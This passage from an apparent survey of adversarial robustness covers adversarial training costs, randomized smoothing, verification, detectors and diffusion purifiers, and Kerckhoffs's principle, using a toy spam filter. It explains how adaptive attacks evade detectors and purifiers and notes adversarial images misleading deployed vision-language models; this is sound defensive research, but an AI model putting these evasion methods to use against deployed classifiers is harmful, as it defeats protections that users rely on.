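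### The cost in computation and accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step PGD attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. By a rough count, an ordinary step takes about three units of computation: one to run the network, one to carry gradients back through it, and one to compute the changes to the weights. Each PGD step needs the first two, so ten steps take 20 units. Their recipe then trains on both the original and the altered image, which takes six more. The total is 26 units, almost nine times as many as an ordinary step.

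The loss of accuracy has a different cause. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some features help classify ordinary inputs but are easy to attack. Suppose one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct class 95% of the time. Each of a hundred weak features averages +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign of the average matches the correct class 99.9% of the time.

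An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can shift the average of the weak features from +0.3 to −0.3. The accuracy of a classifier that uses the weak features then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. A classifier that uses the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.6 cannot flip that feature's sign. Training against this attacker favors the strong feature, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by almost five percentage points.

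Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by 12.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's most robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than its ordinary network, but this comparison understates the loss from adversarial training. The robust network is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, and the best ordinary classifiers are now close to 100% accurate.

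A designer can also recover some accuracy by combining a robust network with another that is more accurate on ordinary images. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of this kind, reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack.

### Other norms and unforeseen changes

The min-max objective covers only changes in the set S. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. RobustBench's usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets the attacker change a single value by 16 times as much. But the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74. Neither set contains the other, so training on one leaves part of the other uncovered. Adversarial boosting of decision trees had the same weakness.

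Some robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. The billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 against ℓ1 attacks, although its training included neither. Singh, Croce and Hein got better results against both kinds of attack by changing how a network's first layers process an image. These gains are empirical, and the training objective does not guarantee that they will extend to other kinds of attack.

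Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes that no attacker caused. In one test with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three ℓ∞-trained networks. Fog is an unfavorable case, however, and according to Ecosyste.ms, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of blur, noise and weather.

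Increasing model size alone seems to help with changes of this kind. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many image models with random noise, masks, pasted objects and shifts in style. Errors fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. According to the conference version, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a tenfold increase in training data reduced errors by only about 3 points. Although both titles refer to adversarial robustness, no attacker optimized these image changes against the model, so the results provide little evidence about evasion.

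### Randomized smoothing

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack could fall tomorrow if someone found a better attack. A certificate rules that out for a particular input. Randomized smoothing obtains one from almost any classifier f by adding random noise to the input:

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

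R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The proof compares the noisy copies of x with those of the altered input x + δ. The two clouds of points overlap, so f cannot treat them very differently. Even if f makes its errors where they do most damage, the top class keeps a probability of at least

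Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). For a change of 0.3 in the example, the probabilities are at least 75% and at most 25%. They meet at 50% when the change reaches 0.64.

In the toy spam filter with σ = 0.5, about 81% of the noisy copies of the message (0.9, 0, 0.4) still score as spam, which gives R = 0.44. This equals the ℓ2 distance from the message to the decision boundary. Smoothing a linear filter therefore proves its existing robustness without increasing it.

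Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. The number of samples limits the radius the defender can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 1.9 at the same σ takes 100,000 copies of a single image. More noise also widens the radius, but only if the classifier still recognizes the noisier images.

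Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, moves each value by a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ∞ attacker in RobustBench's ImageNet test may move every value by four steps, an ℓ2 change of about 6.1.

### Formal verification

A verifier uses a classifier's weights to calculate bounds on its score. With a budget of 0.1, the toy filter's score for the same message must lie between 1.0 − 0.35 and 1.0 + 0.35. Both bounds are positive, so no permitted change can evade the filter.

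In a neural network, the verifier can compute such intervals layer by layer, but they quickly become too wide. For example, if two units always compute the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. A method that tracks only the intervals can only bound the difference between −1 and 1, because it doesn't record that the two values are equal.

Exact methods avoid this by treating each ReLU unit whose input could have either sign as two separate cases. Fifty such units give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good solvers can skip most of them, but the problem gets harder as the network grows. It also gets harder as the budget grows, because a larger budget leaves more units undecided.

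Networks can be trained to be easy to verify, but they lose much of their accuracy. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes one such network, with five layers. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly and is provably robust on 32.24% of images for perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between 32.24% and 32.64%. The 94-layer network at the top of the list has 73.71% accuracy under attack but no proof of robustness. Someone choosing between them would probably take the larger network, since a stronger attack would have to more than halve its measured accuracy before the smaller one was more robust.

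### Do the permitted changes match real attacks?

Adversarial training, smoothing and verification assume nothing about what the attacker knows, but they make strong assumptions about what the attacker can change. Critics argue that the most common of these is wrong.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) based their criticism in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that the attackers who matter usually cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input and have no reason to keep their changes small. In one attack they cite, images of stop signs and pedestrians projected onto and around a road made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. They conclude that no known defense, even an unbroken one, guarantees anything against the attacks that deployed systems are most likely to face.

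The reply from Carlini and colleagues, that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, can be put as an inequality. If T is a set of permitted changes that contains S, then

robust accuracy over T ≤ robust accuracy over S

because the attacker with T can make every change in S as well. A network that fails at 8/255 must also fail against anyone who can make those changes and others besides.

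The inequality applies only if T contains S. This condition holds for someone who uploads an image file, because they can set every pixel. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* shows that this threat is practical, because its attacks misled deployed vision-language models with changes that are hard for people to see. Someone who holds a printed sign in front of a camera cannot control single pixels, and a spammer may have even less control. The toy filter fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but it still stops a spammer who can only raise the "meeting" feature from 0 to its maximum of 1, because that change brings the score down to zero and no lower.

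In the min-max objective, S can be any set of changes the defender can search, not only one bounded by a norm. Tong and colleagues used a more realistic set when they retrained PDF detectors while holding the conserved features fixed. Norm-bounded sets remain popular partly because they are easy to search. Projecting an image back into an ℓ∞ budget takes one line of code, whereas checking that an edited PDF still does harm requires running it in a sandbox.

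## Detecting, rejecting and cleaning inputs

Some defenses act on each input and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. They can reject inputs that lie far from the training data, test inputs for statistical signs of an attack, or purify inputs by altering them to remove whatever an attacker added. These defenses assume that adversarial inputs differ measurably from clean ones. Their designers have also often assumed that the attacker tries to fool only the classifier, not the detector or purifier as well.

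### Fencing in the known classes

The toy spam filter classifies every possible message as spam or legitimate, even in regions where it never saw a training message. For example, it passes a message with features (0.9, 1, 0.3), which scores −0.05, although hardly anyone writes mail so full of both "free" and "meeting". A class-enclosing classifier instead draws a closed boundary around each known class and rejects whatever falls outside these boundaries.

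Suppose legitimate mail clusters around (0.2, 0.3, 0.1). The owner now accepts a message only if it scores below zero and lies within a chosen ℓ2 distance of that point. The table shows the results for the odd message above, the colleague's meeting question (0.6, 0.5, 0), and the spammer who starts from (0.9, 0, 0.4).

| Radius of the fence | Message full of both words | Colleague's message | Smallest ℓ2 change the spammer needs |
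|---|---|---|---|
| no fence | passes | passes | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | blocked | passes | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | blocked | blocked | 0.52 |

A wide boundary rejects messages in the region without training data, but it does not hinder the spammer's easiest evasion, which produces a message inside the boundary. A tight boundary hinders that evasion but also blocks some legitimate mail. Neither boundary stops a spammer who can imitate ordinary messages closely enough.

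Miller and colleagues point out that a stronger attack may be easier to detect, so success does not necessarily rise with the size of the change to the input. This holds only if the attack always uses its whole budget, because an attacker who knows about the detector can make a smaller change than the budget allows.

### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They targeted a particular wrong class in each attack and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to succeed. Without a detector, the average was 2.05 on MNIST.

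Three of the detectors use a second network or an extra class. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. The others either compare statistical distributions or look at the effect of blurring the input or randomizing the computation.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows all its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | catches 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% means flagging 40% of clean images | always succeeds |
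| Second network that reads the image | catches 98% on MNIST; as poor as the extra class on CIFAR-10 | always succeeds; MNIST change rises to 2.31 |
| Second network that reads inner layers | catches 81% on CIFAR-10 but flags 28% of clean images | succeeds with a 34% larger change |
| PCA of the image | works on MNIST, finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | succeeds by leaving the later components alone |
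| Classifying from a few PCA components | no separate test | needs a smaller change than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | catches 62% on MNIST but flags 37% of clean images | no special attack needed |
| Comparing whole sets of images | misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | no special attack needed |
| Kernel density | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST change rises to 3.81 |
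| Dropout randomization | catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | succeeds 98% of the time; MNIST change rises to 3.68 |
| Blurring | undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | needs no larger change |

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. MNIST digits sit inside a border of pixels that are almost always zero, and the attacks usually changed those pixels slightly. PCA of the image detected these changes to the border, which CIFAR-10 photographs don't have.

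The kernel density detector measures how typical an image is of its predicted class t:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images s in Xₜ

Here h is the output of the network's last hidden layer, σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a low value is treated as a sign of attack. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from. The assumption that adversarial examples differ statistically from normal inputs therefore failed, even though the attacker had not tried to hide any difference.

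On MNIST the detector did work, so the informed attacker added a term to the usual objective:

minimize ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · ( f(x') + max(−log KDE(x') − τ, 0) )

As before, f measures how far the image is from the target class. Carlini and Wagner set τ so that the new term falls to zero once the image looks at least as typical as half the training images.

Dropout randomization was the hardest to beat of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, and they call it the only one they did not completely break. It runs the network about 30 times, randomly switching off some units each time, and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. Their first attack combined the classifier and the detector in one function, but the function varied by orders of magnitude, which made gradient descent work badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They then fixed several random versions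 of the network and searched for an image that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. On CIFAR-10, this took a change of 1.1, about five times the usual size, but people still could not see it.

Hiding the detector's parameters from the attacker made little difference. The attacker with limited knowledge trained a similar detector on different data and relied on its attacks transferring to the real one. Against the extra class, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with changes only 4% larger than the same attack needed without the defense. Against dropout, it succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with a change of 4.23.

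Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code, and they found the one that uses the classifier's inner layers very hard to train. Some of the high false-alarm rates may therefore be due to the rebuilt versions rather than the original designs. The informed attacker's successes are harder to attribute to the rebuilding, since several of the same detectors had worked well against the unaware attacker.

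Newer detectors face the same joint attack. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, describes an attacker who maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector, the detector alone kept robust accuracy at only 21% to 23%, with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images. *Learning to Verify* (2026) advises researchers to attack each detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't seem effective just because the attack was weak.

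### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time does not matter, detectors can withstand at most twice the perturbation budget that classifiers can, even though a detector does not have to work out what the original input was.

Take a detector that is robust at distance ε around an image x. It labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier takes two steps:

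1. Run the detector on x̂ and, if it accepts the image, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x' first, but

d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

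so x' lies within the distance at which the detector never accepts a wrong label. Error-correcting codes work the same way: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. However, it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

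The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. Trying only three values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would require checking about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, and no known shortcut is reliable for neural networks. The theorem rules out a detector that is robust at ε when no classifier, however slow, could be robust at ε/2. It does not show that robust detection is impossible, and because the search is so slow, it does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task on which every equally robust classifier is slow.

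Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported 5% error rate on clean images, a 20% false-alarm rate and a 19% miss rate against ℓ2 attacks of size 4. Even if these failures never overlap, the system handles 56% of images correctly. The construction would then give a classifier with 56% robust accuracy against attacks of size 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best then available. None of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough, and most had tested only against fixed attacks.

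The argument that these claims are probably wrong assumes that unlimited computing time would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because adversarially trained classifiers can already label every attacked training image in CIFAR-10 correctly and fail only on new ones. That suggests a shortage of data, which the search does not fix. Bartoldson and colleagues later used more computation to improve robustness by training on synthetic images, but Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computation only after training.

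Results for certified defenses closely match the factor of two. A certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The theorem requires a distance that obeys the inequality above. It does not cover adversarial patches under their usual measure, the number of adjoining pixels changed, because that measure violates the inequality.

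### Washing out the attack

A purifier cleans every input before passing it to the classifier. Simple purifiers compress the image or add noise. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on inputs to AI agents. Accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

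Diffusion models offer a more powerful way to clean an image. They generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first adds noise to the input:

x_noisy = √α · x' + √(1 − α) · η

where η is Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, falls as the designer adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally taking the attacker's change with it. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture.

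DiffPure needs no adversarial examples for training and works with an existing classifier. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Against an attack that slightly warps the image, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.0%, while that of a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 4.8%.

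To attack DiffPure properly, a tester needs the gradient through every denoising step, but storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backward and can accumulate numerical errors. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest when needed.

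| Tester | Gradient through DiffPure | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | treats the purifier as if it did nothing | 86.08% |
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | 42.75% |

Each test used about 500 images, so chance could move a figure by a few points but could not explain a fall of nearly 28 points. On ImageNet, attacking with the exact gradient lowered accuracy from the reported 40.93% to 22%, but this test used only 100 images. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the approximation in the first row fails on diffusion purifiers because they noticeably alter even clean images, whereas compression does not.

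These attacks take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* reports processing 16 images per day on one A100 graphics processor, so testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 625 days. This would be less of an obstacle for an attacker with one valuable target than for a researcher who needs a large sample.

Much of DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from its random noise. Nie and colleagues found that a version with non-random denoising kept only 39.86% accuracy, even under their own weaker attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws and concluded that diffusion purifiers work mostly by avoiding the directions in which an attack is effective, and do little to remove the attacker's change.

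Randomness also makes the results hard to measure. When Du and colleagues purified each of 60 attacked images once, three trials gave accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. Mishandling randomness can make an attack look stronger than it is. DiffAttack's designers had reported that this earlier attack left 46.88% accuracy, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they combined 50 purifications of each image.

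In many settings the attacker can try again. If each purification of a spam image has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. They found robust accuracy below 17.19%. Classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote restored some of the lost accuracy.

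Kassis and colleagues then defeated the majority vote with smooth changes that extend across neighboring pixels, which the added noise does not dilute. Robust accuracy fell to about zero. This attack does not keep to the usual norm budgets, so it does not refute the figures for 8/255, but it weakens the broader hope that diffusion purifiers can handle unanticipated attacks. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, and reports that its own diffusion-based purifier held up substantially better.

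## Kerckhoffs's principle and attackers who know the defense

Distillation, diffusion purifiers and most detectors lost their reported accuracy when testers attacked the complete defense. Nineteenth-century cryptographers faced a similar problem, because military codes were safe only while the enemy did not know how they worked. Their answer was Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Critics of defenses against evasion now usually rely on this principle.

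### From telegraph codes to open design

The Franco-Prussian war of 1870–71 was the first major European war with extensive use of the telegraph. Field officers had to learn secret codes, and any of them might later defect and reveal what they had learned. According to *A French cipher from the late 19th century* (Géraud-Stewart and Naccache, 2020), an enemy who knew how a code worked could break practically every code of the time.

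In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military codes. In Petitcolas's translation (*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023), the second is that the system should work without secrecy, so that no harm results if an enemy steals it. The third is that correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it easily. Many officers have to know the method, so it will probably leak, but two correspondents can replace their key whenever they like.

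Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave Kerckhoffs's principle a mathematical form. It defines a cipher as a family of transformations T₁, …, Tₘ with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, and the key selects one of them. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which includes the family and its probabilities but not the selected key. All the secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse the transformation.

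This definition also covers an enemy who is unsure what kind of cipher the sender uses, since the choice of cipher then counts as part of the key. By the same reasoning, a secret with few possible values gives little protection. If a mail provider secretly uses one of eight published defenses, a spammer can prepare for all eight.

Even a huge number of keys may not make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of an encrypted English message usually leave only one plausible solution.

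Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) extended the principle to computer security under the name "open design". They wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

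### The argument for classifiers

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to evasion. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Attackers will eventually learn or infer how a deployed defense works.
2. Nobody can measure how much protection the secrecy provides, or restore it after a leak.
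3. A claim that a classifier is secure must therefore hold against an attacker who knows its design.

### Will attackers learn the design?

Shannon argues that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic, and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run. He relies on prudence and experience, and gives no figures on how often designs leak.

Kerckhoffs's principle is very persuasive for a malware detector installed on millions of phones, because anyone can buy a phone and take the detector apart. A spam filter that runs only on the provider's servers is harder to study from outside, but the provider's staff know how it works and could reveal it, just as French officers could reveal the design of a military cipher. If 100 people know the design and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about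 63%.

Attackers may not need a leak to learn enough about a classifier to evade it. A spammer can work out the toy filter's weights from a few scores, and outsiders evaded the PDF detector PDFRate while knowing only some of its features.

The argument that attackers will eventually learn the defense is weaker when the defense changes often. If a provider retrains its spam filter every week, stolen weights may be out of date before a spammer can use them. But the general method changes much more slowly, and Kerckhoffs's principle is mainly about the method.

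### Can anyone measure or restore secrecy?

A designer can calculate how much protection some secrets provide. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get past a protection its work factor. They give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. That may be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords per second can try them all in less than half a second.

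They also explain why many computer protections have no calculable work factor. The attacker looks for a mistake rather than trying every possibility in turn, and nobody can reliably estimate how long finding one will take. A secret defense on a classifier has the same problem, since an attacker might guess the method on the first day or never.

Experimenters can measure how much worse a particular attack does with less information. In 2018, for instance, Suciu and colleagues found that a targeted attack usually worked with full knowledge of the classifier but usually failed when the attacker's surrogate model had one layer too few. But a later attack that works better with incomplete information could remove most of that difference, and transfer attacks have improved a great deal since 2018.

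White-box test results also depend on the choice of attack, but they apply more widely, because a defense that withstands every white-box attack within its budget also withstands less informed attackers who make the same kinds of change. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defense that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against white-box attacks.

The second step of the argument, that secrecy cannot be restored, is too broad. It is true of a design, because the owner of a leaked design has to invent another one that attackers cannot guess from the first. But the owner of a leaked password can change it in seconds, and secrets that can be replaced this way are the ones Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

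The conclusion concerns only what a designer can claim, and it doesn't oblige anyone to publish a spam filter. Carlini and colleagues accept that testing a particular spam filter against outsiders calls for different methods from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. A provider can reasonably claim that its filter stops spammers who lack the weights and can send only 100 test messages. Under the principle, the tester should still assume that those spammers know how the defense works. Whether hiding the method also slows real attackers is a separate empirical question.

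Saltzer and Schroeder treat their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, they recommend reviewing the design carefully to make sure that the violation is harmless or that the designer has allowed for it.

### Which secrets are allowed

Carlini and colleagues require a secret to be easy to replace and hard to extract through queries. These two conditions make it possible to compare what defenders of classifiers try to hide.

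| Secret | Can the owner replace it easily? | Can it withstand queries? |
|---|---|---|
| A random number drawn afresh for each input | yes, automatically | yes, because past draws do not help predict the next |
| A fixed random offset added to the score | yes | no |
| A key that controls how the system transforms inputs | only if the classifier works with a new key without retraining | depends on what the outputs reveal |
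| The trained weights | no, because replacement means retraining | often not, and the attacker may not need them |

Fresh randomness clearly meets both conditions, as long as the attacker is assumed to know the distribution. It is therefore a legitimate secret, but not necessarily a useful one. The broken defenses that relied on randomness failed because the attacker could look for a change that worked on average over the random draws.

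A fixed offset fails even if the filter returns only labels. Suppose the owner of the toy filter adds a hidden number between −0.2 and 0.2 to every score, and the spammer knows the weights. The spammer can write a message whose score would be exactly zero without the offset. If the filter labels it spam, the offset is positive. Each further message can halve the remaining range, so five messages narrow it from 0.4 to 0.0125. If the owner changes the offset every hour, the spammer has to repeat those five queries every hour. Frequent replacement is an obstacle only when extracting the secret takes longer than the interval between replacements.

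### Why trained weights make a poor key

Weights are the hardest case because owners have good reasons to hide them and many attackers do not have them. Replacing the weights requires retraining the network, which takes far more computation than drawing a new random number.

New weights may not help much, either. Let s stand for the secret, with probability pₛ for each possible value, and let fₛ be the classifier that results. For an attacker who does not know s, an altered input x' succeeds with probability

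Σₛ pₛ · [fₛ(x') ≠ y]

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier gets x' wrong and 0 otherwise. The secret protects the classifier only if no single x' works for most of its possible values.

Suppose the spammer knows how the toy filter was trained but not which of three training runs produced it. The filters from all three runs have the same constant, −1. The last column shows how much every feature must change for the message (0.9, 0, 0.4) to reach the boundary.

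| Possible weights | Score of the message | Change needed in each feature |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| (1.8, −1.2, 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| (2.2, −0.8, 0.4) | 1.14 | 0.34 |

Changing every feature by 0.34 gets the message past all three filters, so the spammer doesn't need to know which one is in use. Hiding the weights raises the required change from 0.29 to 0.34.

In Shannon's terms, secrecy comes from the attacker's uncertainty about which key the defender chose. That uncertainty gives little protection if all the possible keys produce nearly the same classifier. The transfer of adversarial examples between independently trained networks is evidence that this often happens, though how often depends on the attack and on how similar the networks are.

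Attackers who can't see a model's weights can also use its outputs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that optimization without gradients is often enough to break a defense, although white-box attacks often do better. Hiding weights can still be useful, but a designer who relies on their secrecy has to show that attackers can't succeed through transfer or queries instead.

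### A secret shuffle of the pixels

Some defenses add a key on purpose. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, cite Kerckhoffs's second requirement as the basis of their design. Each image x passes through a block P controlled by a secret key k, and a neural network E classifies the result:

D(x) = the class with the highest score in E(P(x, k))

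In the experiments, P shuffles the pixels of every image in the same secret order. The network trains on shuffled images, so it can still recognize them. The assumed attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but cannot see the key or the network's internal values.

Taran and colleagues call this a gray-box attacker and do not address white-box attacks. Their assumption is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows a secret key. Their argument against white-box defenses is less convincing. They say that defenses against an attacker who knows everything are unlikely to be practical, because every secure algorithm in cryptography has a secret. A cipher needs a secret because the intended reader must be able to do something that the enemy cannot. But a classifier can give everyone the same answer and still be secure,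 provided that no permitted change to the input makes the answer wrong. Randomized smoothing certifies inputs in this way without a long-term secret.

The key also has to meet the two conditions. The owner can generate a new shuffle instantly, but has to retrain the network because it only works with the shuffle it was trained on. Taran and colleagues propose a separate key and classifier for each device, such as each self-driving car, so that someone who extracts the key from one car does not learn the others. They acknowledge that this makes training more complex.

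Taran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who saw the output of P could easily discover the key. The attacker could also train a differentiable copy of P or use BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation. Their defense therefore relies on protected servers or chips to hide the network's internal values.

However, an attacker may be able to evade the classifier without recovering the key. Shuffling is linear, so it does not create flat regions or jumps in the score. If the system returned scores, the attacker could estimate the gradient for a 784-pixel MNIST image with 785 queries. If it returned only labels, the stated threat model would still allow a decision-based attack.

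The number of possible keys does not indicate how much security they provide. There are 784! ways to shuffle 784 pixels, or about 10¹⁹³⁰, but with a linear model, every key produces the same classifier. If the owner of the toy filter shuffles its three features into the order "exclamation marks, free, meeting" and retrains, the new weights are (0.5, 2, −1), and every message gets the same score as before.

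Shuffling matters more for a convolutional network, the type that Taran and colleagues used, because its filters detect patterns among neighboring pixels. A network trained on shuffled images has to learn different patterns, so attacks built on an ordinary network may transfer to it less well. Their experiments used FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 test images from MNIST and 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They concluded that a simple transformation with a secret key can be a reasonable defense against gradient-based attacks.

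An attacker who knows the method could do better than the attacks in those tests by training several surrogates, each with a different shuffle, and searching for a single change that fools most of them. This attack corresponds to the formula for a hidden secret, with k in place of s. The other obvious test is a query-based attack.

### What the principle requires of a test

If the attacker knows the defense, evaluators have to test it with adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues call these tests the most important part of any paper that proposes a defense, and ask designers to consider every attack that could plausibly defeat it.

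Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough to test a new defense, even if they are the best available, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defenses. Designers also find it easy to believe in a defense they have worked on for months. Carlini and colleagues advise them to try as hard as they can to break the defense once it is finished.

The advice partly corrects an unintended effect of earlier research. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors included an attacker unaware of the detector, to show that some detectors failed even then. Other researchers later cited the study to justify testing only against such an attacker. Carlini and Wagner now regret not making their purpose explicit, and discourage citing the study in support of that threat model.

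### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. They circumvented all thirteen, although every one had been presented as robust to white-box attacks and most had been tested against some kind of adaptive attack.

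One of the thirteen defenses was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the k largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer's two largest values are 3.0 and 2.9. The network keeps the 3.0. If a slight change to the image raises the 2.9 to 3.1, the network keeps that value instead, and the final score may jump.

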